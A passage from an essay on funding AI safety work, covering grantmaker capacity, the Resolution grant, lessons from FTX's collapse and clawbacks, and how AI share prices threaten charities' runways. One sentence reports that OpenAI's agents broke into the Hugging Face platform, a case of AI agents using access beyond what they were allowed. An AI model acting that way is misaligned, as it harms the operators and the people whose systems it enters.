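| Lightcone Commons | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Manifund | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All nine | 107 | 5.1 | 16.6 |

The 2025 figures are too low for any funder that has added grantmakers since. Longview's figure would be $10 million per grantmaker instead of $4.6 million if it were based on the six AI grantmakers it had at the end of 2025. The workload per person has therefore probably risen by less than the threefold increase shown in the bottom row.

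The ratio also combines very different jobs. The Counterfactual essay counts only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the whole field, which implies that many of these 107 employees do something else. At Coefficient Giving, three investigators on the technical AI safety team moved $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million each. At Manifund, one employee was able to oversee 234 grants that year because outside regrantors chose many of them. The count excludes these regrantors and the outside evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

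A high ratio can mean that staff are rushing or that they are making larger grants. Coefficient Giving is doing some of both. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It has also shortened its investigations and let grantmakers closer to each project make more of the decisions.

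The ratio does not directly measure the quality of the grants. The best evidence on quality comes from Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, who is quoted in the Counterfactual essay. Hazell's team tripled its headcount in a year, roughly tripled its grants, and thought the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If a shortage of good projects had been the main limit, the extra staff should have had to accept worse ones. This is a team's opinion of its own grants, but it suggests that in 2025 the field had more fundable work than its grantmakers could handle.

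That may not hold for a much larger increase. If the new donors bring AI safety funding to between $5 billion and $8 billion a year, funders would need 300 to 480 employees at the 2026 ratio. At $47 million per investigator, they would need about 110 to 170 investigators, two to six times as many grantmakers as the field has now. Many of the best candidates already do research or run organisations, so hiring them as grantmakers would reduce the supply of projects. They might still be more valuable as grantmakers. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* rejects the idea that the job is mostly sorting proposals, and Muehlhauser notes that grantmakers also create projects by recruiting founders.

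### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving announced its $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026. The new organisation wants principled reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also do so in situations that people can't easily control. It plans to pursue several mathematical and experimental approaches at once, with AI doing a growing share of the work. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leads Resolution.

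Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Only $108 million of the grant is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. At its launch, Resolution had said it wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million initially and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The unconditional part alone falls within that fundraising range, and the full grant exceeds it.

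For a staff of 40 to 80, $160 million is $2 million to $4 million per person. The announcement gives no end date for the grant. If it were spent over four years, that would be $500,000 to $1 million per person per year, which is plausible for an organisation that pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and plans to use AI heavily.

The condition addresses a difficulty with funding new organisations. A director with a small grant can't promise several years of work to senior people, who may have to leave secure jobs to join. But if the funder pays everything at once, the money may go unused, or the director may hire weaker candidates to spend it. A two-part grant lets the director make serious offers while the funder keeps some of the money until it is needed. Hypothetically, Coefficient Giving might release $26 million when Resolution reaches 40 staff and another $26 million when its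 computing bills pass an agreed level. If hiring stalled at 30 people and the computing bills stayed low, the $52 million could go to other projects.

Such terms don't remove the temptation to hire too many people, and may add to it if the funder measures hiring success by headcount. Paying for research results instead would avoid that problem but would be hard here, because nobody can say with much confidence after two years whether a new theory of alignment is on the right track.

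The grant adds fewer people to the field than Resolution employs, because the founding team moved from existing groups. Three of the seven people named as founders came from UK AISI's alignment group, which had been running the institute's joint funding round, the Alignment Project. The other four came from Timaeus, the research group that Manifund's regrantors had helped to start. Resolution is betting that these researchers will achieve more in one organisation, with engineers and a large computing budget, than they did apart. It argues that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, researchers in separate groups who exchange ideas every six months will have few chances to do so.

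By September, Resolution had also taken in a five-person team that studies the mathematical foundations of agency. That is fast growth, but the team's members were already active in the field. One of them, Gillen, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally ranks efforts to delay it above technical research. A donor who expects superintelligence soon could reasonably ask whether the conditional money should reward hiring such a team.

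### What happened to MacKenzie Scott's recipients

The best data on sudden large gifts come from outside AI. MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon, gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations in five years, with no restrictions on how or when they spent it. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) surveyed organisations that had received her gifts between 2020 and early 2024. Of the more than 1,900 invited, 813 took part (43 percent). The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the recipient's budget in the previous year.

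Eighty-one percent of the leaders said their organisation had no challenges receiving or using the gift, and 2 percent reported a major one. About half said fundraising had become easier, although 7 percent said at least one funder had told them it was leaving because of the gift. Roughly a quarter expected at least some difficulty covering the continuing costs of what the gift had paid for.

The researchers also compared the tax filings of about 1,000 recipients with those of nonprofits that had similar budgets, fields and sources of income. Before adjusting for inflation, recipients' spending grew by nearly 50 percent in the two years after the gift, while the comparison group's grew by about 25 percent. So a gift worth about three-quarters of a year's budget led to noticeable but fairly moderate growth.

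By mid-2024, much of the money was still unspent. The median organisation that received its gift in 2020 had spent 60 percent of it, and the median 2021 recipient had spent 40 percent. Only 15 percent of all respondents had spent everything. The median gift in 2020 was $8 million, so a typical recipient from that year had spent a little over $1 million a year. Many organisations put money into reserves or endowments.

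These results support large, flexible grants to established AI safety organisations, but they are weak evidence about new ones. The median respondent had 50 staff, and Scott's team had looked for stable finances, experienced leaders and several years of results. The comparison group didn't necessarily have those strengths. The leaders were also judging their own work, and the researchers couldn't check whether organisations with problems were less likely to reply. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which ran the study, had received $10 million from Scott, though it paid for the research with other donors' money. It says the long-term effects could take decades to understand.

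Scott's recipients also worked in many fields, so they weren't all trying to hire the same few hundred specialists. They seem to have coped with the money partly by spending it slowly. A donor who wants results before 2028 can't conclude from their experience that spending fast is safe.

### Fast Grants

Fast Grants is a better test of speed. According to Fortune (2023), it began with a five-minute call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who worried that government agencies were too slow to fund research on COVID-19. The founders' own account, a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), reports that scientists could apply in less than half an hour and were promised a decision within 48 hours. The first round met that deadline, but later rounds took up to two weeks.

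The programme received more than 6,000 applications and awarded more than $50 million in over 260 grants, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Four part-time staff ran it, and 20 reviewers spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each. Reviewers therefore averaged four to eight minutes per application, even though at least three people reviewed every winning project. A project could win without unanimous support if one or two reviewers were enthusiastic.

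In a survey of recipients, 64 percent said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The founders are more cautious, and think most recipients might eventually have found money elsewhere and that the programme brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. They also say it didn't change the timeline for vaccines. Because grateful recipients are poor judges of what would have happened without the grant, a follow-up of rejected applicants who had nearly won would have been more informative. The thousands of rejections should have included plenty of them.

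The founders could move quickly partly because they accepted only scientists who already ran laboratories and were working on COVID-19. They had staff, equipment and a reputation that reviewers could check in minutes, and needed only money. Some AI safety applicants are in the same position, such as a professor who needs computing power for a study that students are ready to start. A decision in 48 hours wouldn't much help a new policy institute that has no director.

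Even during the pandemic, slower institutions often delayed projects that had been funded quickly. Fast Grants funded several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, mostly because university review boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. AI safety groups that need visas, secure offices or access to unreleased models should expect similar delays.

### Rapid grants in AI safety

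Several schemes in the field already work this way on a small scale, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot's grants to individuals and new projects, and Manifund's regranting. Manifund's staff, who once waited about five months for a $90,000 grant from SFF, argue that a recipient who hears a month sooner can often start hiring a month sooner.

These schemes are useful mainly for getting people started. Together, the three handle roughly $20 million a year, around 1 percent of the funding expected in 2026. At Manifund's average of about $15,000 per regrant, spending $1 billion would take more than 65,000 grants. A fast scheme could spend that much only by making much larger grants, which deserve more checking.

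### Plans for spending billions

In spring 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for essays on several questions about AI. One was what a person in charge of the OpenAI Foundation should do, and when. Patel, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, remarked that nobody seemed to have a concrete idea of how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars productively to make AI go well. More than 600 essays arrived. (Manifund ran a smaller contest on how to manage the coming money and other topics, and Manifund liked the entries enough to name 12 winners instead of three.)

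Patel, in *Blog prize winners*, gave first place to Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University. Pannu would spend $40 billion to $60 billion over ten years on ending the spread of diseases through indoor air, mainly with lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears to be safe for people. This would protect against an engineered pandemic as well as seasonal flu. The plan has four overlapping stages:

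| Years | Cost | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | $5 billion | Safety studies and trials, to settle what the lamps must be able to do |
| 1 to 5 | $15 billion | Binding promises to buy up to 10 million lamps that meet the standard |
| 2 to 7 | $15 to $25 billion | Lamps in hospitals, schools, airports and busy workplaces |
| 1 to 10 | $3 to $5 billion | A public campaign and training for officials who would take over the work |

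The stages add up to $38 billion to $50 billion, slightly less than the headline range. The plan's great advantage is that it needs far fewer specialists per dollar than research does, because most of the money goes to buying and installing equipment. The purchase promises are also a little like the conditional part of the Resolution grant, since they are paid only if manufacturers produce lamps that meet the standard. But the plan depends heavily on early trials meant to show that the lamps cut transmission by more than 30 percent, and it starts paying for installation before those trials are due to end. Pannu, who sits on the board of Blueprint Biosecurity, also proposes that its director lead the $5 billion research stage. Patel disclosed the board seat, but a funder would still want independent advice on the appointment.

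Pathways AI's entry suggests other uses of money that need few staff. For instance, the foundation could back insurers against catastrophic losses from AI so that they would be willing to cover hospitals and local governments. Most of the capital would serve as a guarantee and might never be paid out. That could be valuable, but a $10 billion guarantee doesn't pay for $10 billion of safety work, and insurance can't compensate anyone for extinction.

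The Counterfactual essay proposes spending on media and politics, where advertising agencies, studios and campaigns already know how to spend billions. It compares Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which spent $1.1 billion, with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which spent $310,000 in 2025. The essay is right that this spending could grow quickly, but it is less convincing about results. One of its examples, a documentary on AI with an Oscar-winning director and rave reviews, took $713,480 at the US box office, or about 64,000 tickets. The essay attributes the low sales to the method of distribution and recommends streaming. That may be right, but the essay also found that voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues, and nobody knows how much an advertising campaign would change that.

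The entry from the history newsletter FreakTakes suggests a slower alternative, with Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation as the model. Weaver put about 80 percent of the budget for natural sciences into molecular biology for around two decades, although many key experiments barely worked in the first five years. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel laureates, 15 of whom had received Rockefeller money. The example may partly reflect hindsight, since few people write essays about funders who backed a failed field for 20 years. It is also of little help to donors who expect an intelligence explosion by 2030.

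### The costs of haste

Funders who hurry will back more weak projects. This is acceptable if the failures are harmless and the successes are large, which is the usual defence of small early grants. That defence is weaker for advocacy, where a clumsy campaign can damage the reputation of everyone on the same side, and for research that could speed up dangerous AI.

Haste can also shut out the people a project is meant to help. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* cites Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to schools in Newark, New Jersey. Residents first heard about it on Oprah Winfrey's television show, and the plan relied on expensive consultants. According to the essay, the plan failed to improve outcomes and caused turmoil in the community. Speed may not have been the main cause, since planners with plenty of time can also ignore local people,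 but consulting them takes time that a hurried donor may not allow.

The same essay reports a warning that opportunists are already looking for easy ways to get the AI money. It is hard to predict how many will apply. Fast Grants had virtually no spam among its first 4,000 applications, but it was open only to established scientists. A fund open to anyone with an idea can't expect so little.

If an organisation of 20 people gets 50 percent more money and spends it on raises to keep its staff from leaving for a rival safety group, the field pays more for the same work. Higher pay is much more useful when it brings new people into the field. The Counterfactual essay suggests offering senior researchers at AI companies the $500,000 to $1 million a year that most of them earn now. Hiring a hundred of them would cost up to $100 million a year, which the new donors could easily afford. Resolution's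 pay won't match the equity that AI companies offer, so it will probably attract people more easily from universities and other nonprofits than from those companies.

Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of founders by recruiting the same people as everyone else, and that it may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. It plans to pass on some of its grant to outside research and shared infrastructure, and has promised to speak up for smaller organisations with funders. Donors can also help expand groups that already have managers and a reputation. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, received more than $30 million from several funders. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it planned to train over 20 fellows a year, start a technical governance team and hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two. The training programme should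 add people to the field.

### Spending early to build capacity

The best argument for accepting some of these costs is that an organisation's ability to use new money depends partly on earlier spending. Suppose a good organisation can double its staff each year. If it starts with ten people in January 2027, it has 80 by January 2030. If it starts two years later, it has only 20 by then. Extra money in 2030 can't quickly close that gap, unless AI has become a good substitute for experienced staff. Timaeus began with a few small grants, and three years later it supplied more than half of Resolution's founding team.

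But by this argument, some kinds of early spending are better than others. Training researchers and managers, hiring grantmakers and testing new founders with small grants all increase how much money the field can use later. A large grant that mainly moves experienced people from one safety group to another adds much less, unless they become far more productive there. Donors will also need some patience because of the scale involved. Even if Resolution spent all of its $160 million in one year, the field would need about 30 more organisations like it to use $5 billion a year.

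## The FTX Future Fund and reliance on one source of wealth

Organisations that grow quickly to use new money are in trouble if the money stops. Many charities learned this in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund closed less than nine months after it opened.

Most of the FTX Future Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with large contributions from three of his colleagues. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if there were enough good projects. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. His team included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Will MacAskill, who now advises large donors to keep most of their money invested.

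### Four months of grants

The fund tried several methods at once to learn how to give away very large sums. By the end of June 2022, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million and expected to add another $25 million soon (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*).

| Method | Grants and investments | $ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects the staff found themselves | 25 | 73 |
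| Regranting | 168 | 31 |
| Open call | 69 | 26 |

At that pace, the fund would have given about $400 million in a year, as much as all the AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving published for 2025. But only about 15 percent went to AI. The rest went to causes such as preventing pandemics and growing the effective altruism movement.

The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4 percent. The staff were disappointed because they had hoped to attract founders from outside their own circles and got few. They estimated that their other work produced more than twice as much value per hour than the open call did. One reader pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to develop an idea, so the deadline may have kept newcomers away.

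Regranting went better. The FTX Future Fund offered a first group of 21 people budgets that typically started at $250,000, to spend within about six months (*Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). By April the program had more than 100 regrantors, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for the trial. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. One review took less than 24 hours, which let a law student turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy.

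The fund's staff judged that they would have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. But the grants were at most a few months old, and the staff were judging grants they had approved themselves. The fund planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX collapsed within weeks of the trial's end.

### The collapse

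In early November 2022 FTX could not pay customers who wanted their deposits back. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's staff resigned on November 10. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its existing commitments. They gave no total for these commitments. They offered to help grantees in their personal capacities.

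People who had been promised grants but not yet paid had to find another funder or stop work. The bankrupt company could ask those who had been paid to return the money.

### How clawback works

A clawback is a legal demand that somebody return money already received. When a company that gave to charity goes bankrupt in the United States, the process is roughly this:

1. The bankruptcy creates an estate, which holds the company's remaining property for the people it owes. At FTX these were mostly customers.
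2. The estate's managers look for payments the company made before it failed. Federal law lets them go back two years, and state laws often let them go back further.
3. They can reverse a payment that the company made in order to cheat its creditors. They can also reverse one that it made while insolvent if it got too little in return. Gifts are especially vulnerable, because the company gets nothing it could sell to repay anyone.
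4. The charity can show that it acted in good faith, but that protects it only to the extent that it gave the company something of value. Doing good work with the money generally doesn't count, and having spent it all is no defence.
5. If the charity has passed the money on, the estate can pursue the next recipient. A researcher who earned the money as wages and knew nothing of the fraud has a much better defence than the charity.

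The rule is harsh on charities, but the alternative is to let them keep money that may have belonged to FTX's customers.

The largest known settlement in effective altruism involved Effective Ventures, two linked charities in Britain and the United States that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, the two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024) put the British charity's share at $4.3 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one.

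The settlement money came either from FTX originally or from other donors who agreed to this use. So some donors may have paid for FTX's fraud with money that could have gone to charity. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud, but this did not reduce the settlement. The organisation has since tightened its checks on donors and decided to split its projects into separate legal entities.

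Small recipients fared better, at least those that got FTX money through Effective Ventures. The estate's lawyers told the court that suing many of them would cost more than it was worth.

Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, was too large to escape the FTX estate's claims. By its own account, it had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent nearly all of it by the time of the collapse. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

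### The effect on the rest of the field

Cook and Corlouer calculate that Bankman-Fried held more than half of the wealth that effective altruist charities thought they could eventually draw on. His fortune disappeared within days.

When funding dropped back to its earlier level, the number of people looking for grants did not fall with it. Some had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations. With more projects competing for the money, the funding bar rose. Suppose a funder with $100 million supports 100 projects that need $1 million each. A second funder doubles the money, and 60 more good projects start. If the second funder then stops giving, 160 projects need money and 60 must go without, including some that the first funder would have supported if the second had never existed.

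Nobody knows how many people made career decisions they later regretted, though one guess is in the hundreds. Other grantmakers lost money too. For example, the Future Fund's $15 million grant to Longview was meant for Longview to give away.

### Fraud, volatile wealth and dependence

FTX could have done much of the same damage even if Bankman-Fried had committed no crimes. The source of the money was fraudulent, but the fund's promises also depended on a volatile asset, and many projects had expanded to match one donor's funding. Giving quickly affected each of these three problems differently.

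#### Fraud

Slower grantmaking would probably not have exposed the fraud. In the comments under the letter by Beckstead and colleagues, former staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, discussed the firm's bitter split in 2018. The complaints reportedly included poor safeguards for moving money, although the people involved disagreed about the details. Habryka wrote in the same comments that he had warned many colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty. These warnings mostly stayed private for about four years, partly because people feared retaliation. Haste in 2022 doesn't explain why they didn't spread earlier.

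Lightcone took FTX's grants anyway, partly so that other funders would have more money for other projects. It borrowed from a different funder to buy a property because a long-term tie to FTX seemed riskier. Borrowing elsewhere was sensible, but it did not protect the grants from clawback.

Haste made the clawback more painful, because a charity can return whatever part of a grant it still has in the bank but must find the rest elsewhere. The fund also seemed to be behind on its paperwork. In comments under the launch announcement, several universities asked for basic details about the foundation, and a representative of the University of California, Irvine wrote that it couldn't confirm the foundation's charitable status. This wasn't evidence of fraud, but a fund about to give away $100 million should have had that information ready.

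#### Volatile wealth

The fund's donors had most of their wealth in one young industry, cryptocurrency. They could have lost most of it in a price crash even if no one had committed a crime.

Promising grants quickly is dangerous because the promises can exceed the donor's assets. Paying quickly protects grantees if the donor is honest, because a later fall in the value of the donor's shares doesn't affect money already paid. If the donor is fraudulent, quick payment mainly increases the amount a charity may have to return.

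#### Dependence

Speed probably did the most harm here. A charity that starts on a regrant in April and runs out of money in November doesn't have time to find several donors, as one that grows over five years does. The regranting programme sought out people and projects that other funders didn't know about. This was its main strength, but it also meant that many recipients had no other funder to turn to.

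### How much of this applies to AI wealth

Clawback is the problem least likely to recur on a large scale. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports Kaufman's view that gifts from legitimately earned shares would be safe even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This is mostly right, because when an Anthropic employee sells shares and donates the proceeds, the money comes from an investor who chose to buy the shares. If Anthropic later goes bankrupt, its creditors have no claim on that money.

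There are exceptions. If a company gives cash to charity while it is insolvent, its creditors might be able to recover the cash. The shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are also less secure than those in an employee's donor-advised fund, because Anthropic owns the company that holds them, and Anthropic's creditors could claim that company. Donors who borrow heavily can also go bankrupt, even if they earned their shares honestly.

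Borrowing is a realistic worry. Aschenbrenner left the Future Fund, worked at OpenAI and then started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness. Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign* reports that the fund grew from a few hundred million dollars to well over $20 billion in less than two years. In July 2026 its main holdings fell by around 30 percent. The fund had bought many of them with borrowed money, so its lenders demanded cash and it had to sell all its publicly traded shares. Many of those shares were still worth far more than a year earlier, so Aschenbrenner could be right about AI and still lose control of the portfolio.

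AI wealth poses almost the same problem of volatility as FTX's did. Of the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety work in 2026, about $1.4 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. All of these invest in AI or rely heavily on donors who do. They also have other assets, so a crash wouldn't wipe out the whole $1.4 billion, but nearly four-fifths of the field's expected funding is exposed to some degree.

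Coefficient Giving's position matters most. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that this is most of its portfolio. Nobody has confirmed the figure. Bass also alleges that the field exists to promote Anthropic, but that doesn't follow from who holds the shares.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

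### Chen's question about a crash

Austin Chen of Manifund wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and published it in late November. Its first question is how likely it is that the value or revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies will fall drastically, perhaps by 80 percent, within two years. One person who commented before publication reported an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. The estimate is rough, but there seems to be no better one in print.

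An 80 percent fall would take Anthropic from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion, only a little below the $380 billion at which investors valued it in February 2026. The founders' pledge would shrink from $112 billion to about $22 billion.

AI shares fell this autumn. Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat* described a rout in October that would make it harder for other companies to list. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic still went public during the decline, at a price above its planned range. So the decline has not yet cost charities much, but it shows that the shares many AI donors hold can drop together.

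A 10 percent chance of losing 80 percent of the money amounts to an average loss of 8 percent, but charities will either carry on as planned or lose most of their income. A donor who looked only at the average might not prepare for the larger loss, and a research team that has broken up is hard to put back together.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth far less in that world. This makes sense if shares fall because AI has stopped improving, but much less if investors run short of cash or if a government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival, a possibility Chen raises. In those cases, the danger could be as great as before, with much less money to address it.

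A crash also threatens giving more when a funder was spending quickly beforehand. After an 80 percent fall, the OpenAI Foundation would still have about $33 billion. It could keep approving grants at its 2026 rate for more than 20 years, though its $25 billion commitment would take up three-quarters of the remaining money. After the same fall, Good Ventures' Anthropic shares would be worth about $1.5 billion if Bass's figure is right, which would cover a year and a half of Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety grants.

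### A charity's runway

Runway is how long an organisation can pay its bills before it runs out of money. Suppose a charity spends $5 million a year, has $2.5 million in reserve, and gets 80 percent of its budget, or $4 million, from one donor, a share Todd found was common in AI safety. If that donor's shares crash and they cut the gift by 80 percent, the charity gets $800,000 from them. With $1 million from others, its income is $1.8 million, which leaves a shortfall of $3.2 million a year and a runway of about nine months.

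| What happens | New income, $ million | Spending, $ million | Runway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An 80 percent donor cuts gifts by 80 percent | 1.8 | 5 | 9 months |
| The same, but the charity at once cuts spending by 30 percent | 1.8 | 3.5 | 18 months |
| The largest donor supplied only 30 percent, and others keep giving | 3.8 | 5 | 25 months |
| Every donor cuts gifts by 80 percent | 1 | 5 | 7.5 months |

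The last row is the most worrying, because a charity with ten donors is no safer than a charity with one if all ten hold Anthropic shares.

An early 30 percent cut roughly doubles the runway, but directors tend to wait because they hope the donor will recover and don't want to dismiss people they have just hired. The table leaves out redundancy pay and office leases, so real runways would be shorter.

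### Ways to limit the damage

#### Paying up front

A donor who intends to support a project for three years can pay for all three at the start. If the charity keeps the money in cash or short-term government bonds, a fall in AI shares won't reduce its value. The donor gives up some control, which is why Coefficient Giving attached conditions to part of its grant to Resolution. Coefficient Giving could still protect that part by selling shares now and setting the proceeds aside. If there is real doubt about where a donor's money came from, the charity should investigate before accepting it, however the donor plans to pay.

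#### Multi-year commitments

Multi-year commitments help charities to hire, but a donor may be unable to keep them if the assets meant to fund them lose value. A donor who promises $4 million a year for three years owes $12 million. If the donor holds that $12 million in AI shares and they fall by 80 percent before the first payment, only $2.4 million is left. The Future Fund's grantees also had commitments before FTX collapsed. A charity deciding how many people to hire should ask whether its donor has already sold enough shares to pay.

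#### Reserves

A reserve helps whatever the reason for a funding cut. In the example above, raising the reserve from $2.5 million to $5 million would double the runway, even if every donor cut back at once. The extra $2.5 million would fund no safety work while held in reserve, and a donor who expects an intelligence explosion by 2028 may object to that. But the charity would have to set the money aside only once, and it would then have more time to replace lost income before dismissing its best people.

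Much larger reserves are harder to justify. If every AI safety organisation held a full year's spending, the field would tie up something like $1.8 billion. Donors could hold some of that in a shared emergency fund instead, because not every organisation will need it at the same time. But many would need it at once in a crash that hit all AI wealth, so the fund would have to be large and hold no AI shares.

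#### Exit grants

An exit grant is a final payment from a funder that has decided to leave. A year of reduced support gives the recipient time to look for other donors or close in an orderly way. Exit grants work well when a funder changes its priorities, as Good Ventures did in 2024, but a funder that has lost its money can't pay one unless somebody set the money aside beforehand. The simplest solution is to include the exit grant in the original payment. A charity with a three-year grant could then keep the last six months' money untouched until another funder commits.

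#### Selling shares early

Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees are already worried about their own finances. The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) reports that in nearly every meeting, wealth advisers are asked what happens if AI is a bubble, and that staff are diversifying their investments.

Donors can do the same with money meant for charity. Suppose an employee has $9 million of Anthropic shares in a donor-advised fund and plans to give $1 million a year. One option is to sell $3 million of shares once the lock-up ends, to cover three years of grants, and keep the rest.

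| | Sell nothing | Sell $3 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares fall by 80 percent | $1.8 million | $4.2 million |
| Shares double | $18 million | $15 million |

Selling a third of the shares more than doubles what is left after a crash, and reduces the total by a sixth if the shares double. MacAskill expects growth of tenfold or more, and a donor who agrees will find selling more expensive. But even that donor has to pay for the next three years of grants, and can sell enough shares to cover them while keeping the rest in case they grow.

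Lock-ups prevent most of these sales until 2027, and the price may fall when they end. Liberation Project's *Anthropic IPO. The AI Bailout. Your 401k. Exit liquidity* (2026), a partisan newsletter, notes that Anthropic offered only about 7 percent of its shares to the public, so investors have not shown that they would buy the rest at the same price. The newsletter gives no calculation for its guess of about $5 a share. Still, donors who wait for others to sell first may get a worse price.

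#### Limits on dependence

A charity could refuse to take more than, say, half of its budget from one donor. That may be reasonable for an established organisation, but it can be impossible for a new one, because somebody has to make the first grant. Timaeus would probably not have started if its founders had insisted on a broad base of support.

The usual version of this rule also fails to address the main danger in 2026, which is that seemingly independent donors hold shares in the same few companies. A more useful rule would limit how much of a charity's income comes from AI wealth as a whole. Few AI safety groups could meet a strict limit of this kind today. Those that want to get closer can seek funding from governments, foundations whose money comes from other industries, and small donors who give out of their salaries. None of these sources is completely safe if AI slows down. According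 to one of Chen's commenters, Anthropic employees seem to think that a slowdown would bring down the whole economy. But a government that loses tax revenue in a recession is unlikely to cut a research programme by 80 percent in one year.

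## Judging grants without an agreed measure of success

A donor can read a charity's accounts and see how long its reserves would last, but will find it much harder to learn whether the charity makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. That would be an enormous achievement for one grant, but a catastrophe would be unlikely with or without it, and nobody could tell from the outcome whether the grant had helped.

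A malaria charity can compare villages that got bednets with villages that didn't, but a donor can't observe what would have happened without a particular AI safety group. Waiting for results doesn't help much either. A research grant made in 2026 may matter only once somebody builds a system that can do great harm, and by then it may be too late to learn from a bad grant. Some grants also make things worse, so a donor can't assume that a grant's effect is positive.

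*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) compares ten ways of judging such grants. Randomised trials would be best but are impossible here. The other methods are substitutes, and each can mislead.

### The bar for global health

Coefficient Giving does have a benchmark for its work on global health and wellbeing. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit of benefit as the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving assumes that a 1 percent rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 units to someone who earns $500 a year. It values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. Studies of how much income people would give up for such a year support values from 25,000 to 500,000 units.

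*GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* recounts that Coefficient Giving first based its funding bar on cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, which is around 100 units per dollar by the arithmetic above. The bar later rose to 2,000, or a year of healthy life for $50. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut to 1,000, or a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving lowered the bar because it expected far more money from Good Ventures and other donors and could therefore fund projects further down its list, not because the available projects had got worse.

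A funder can apply the bar to uncertain projects. In one simplified example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators would have to approve the scanner, use it, and then get manufacturers to remove the lead. The funder multiplies its best guesses for these steps and expects the project to reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16 percent, which is worth 2.3 billion units, or about 6,500 per dollar. The probabilities are guesses, but researchers can measure the harm that lead does and could later test paint samples to see whether the plan had worked.

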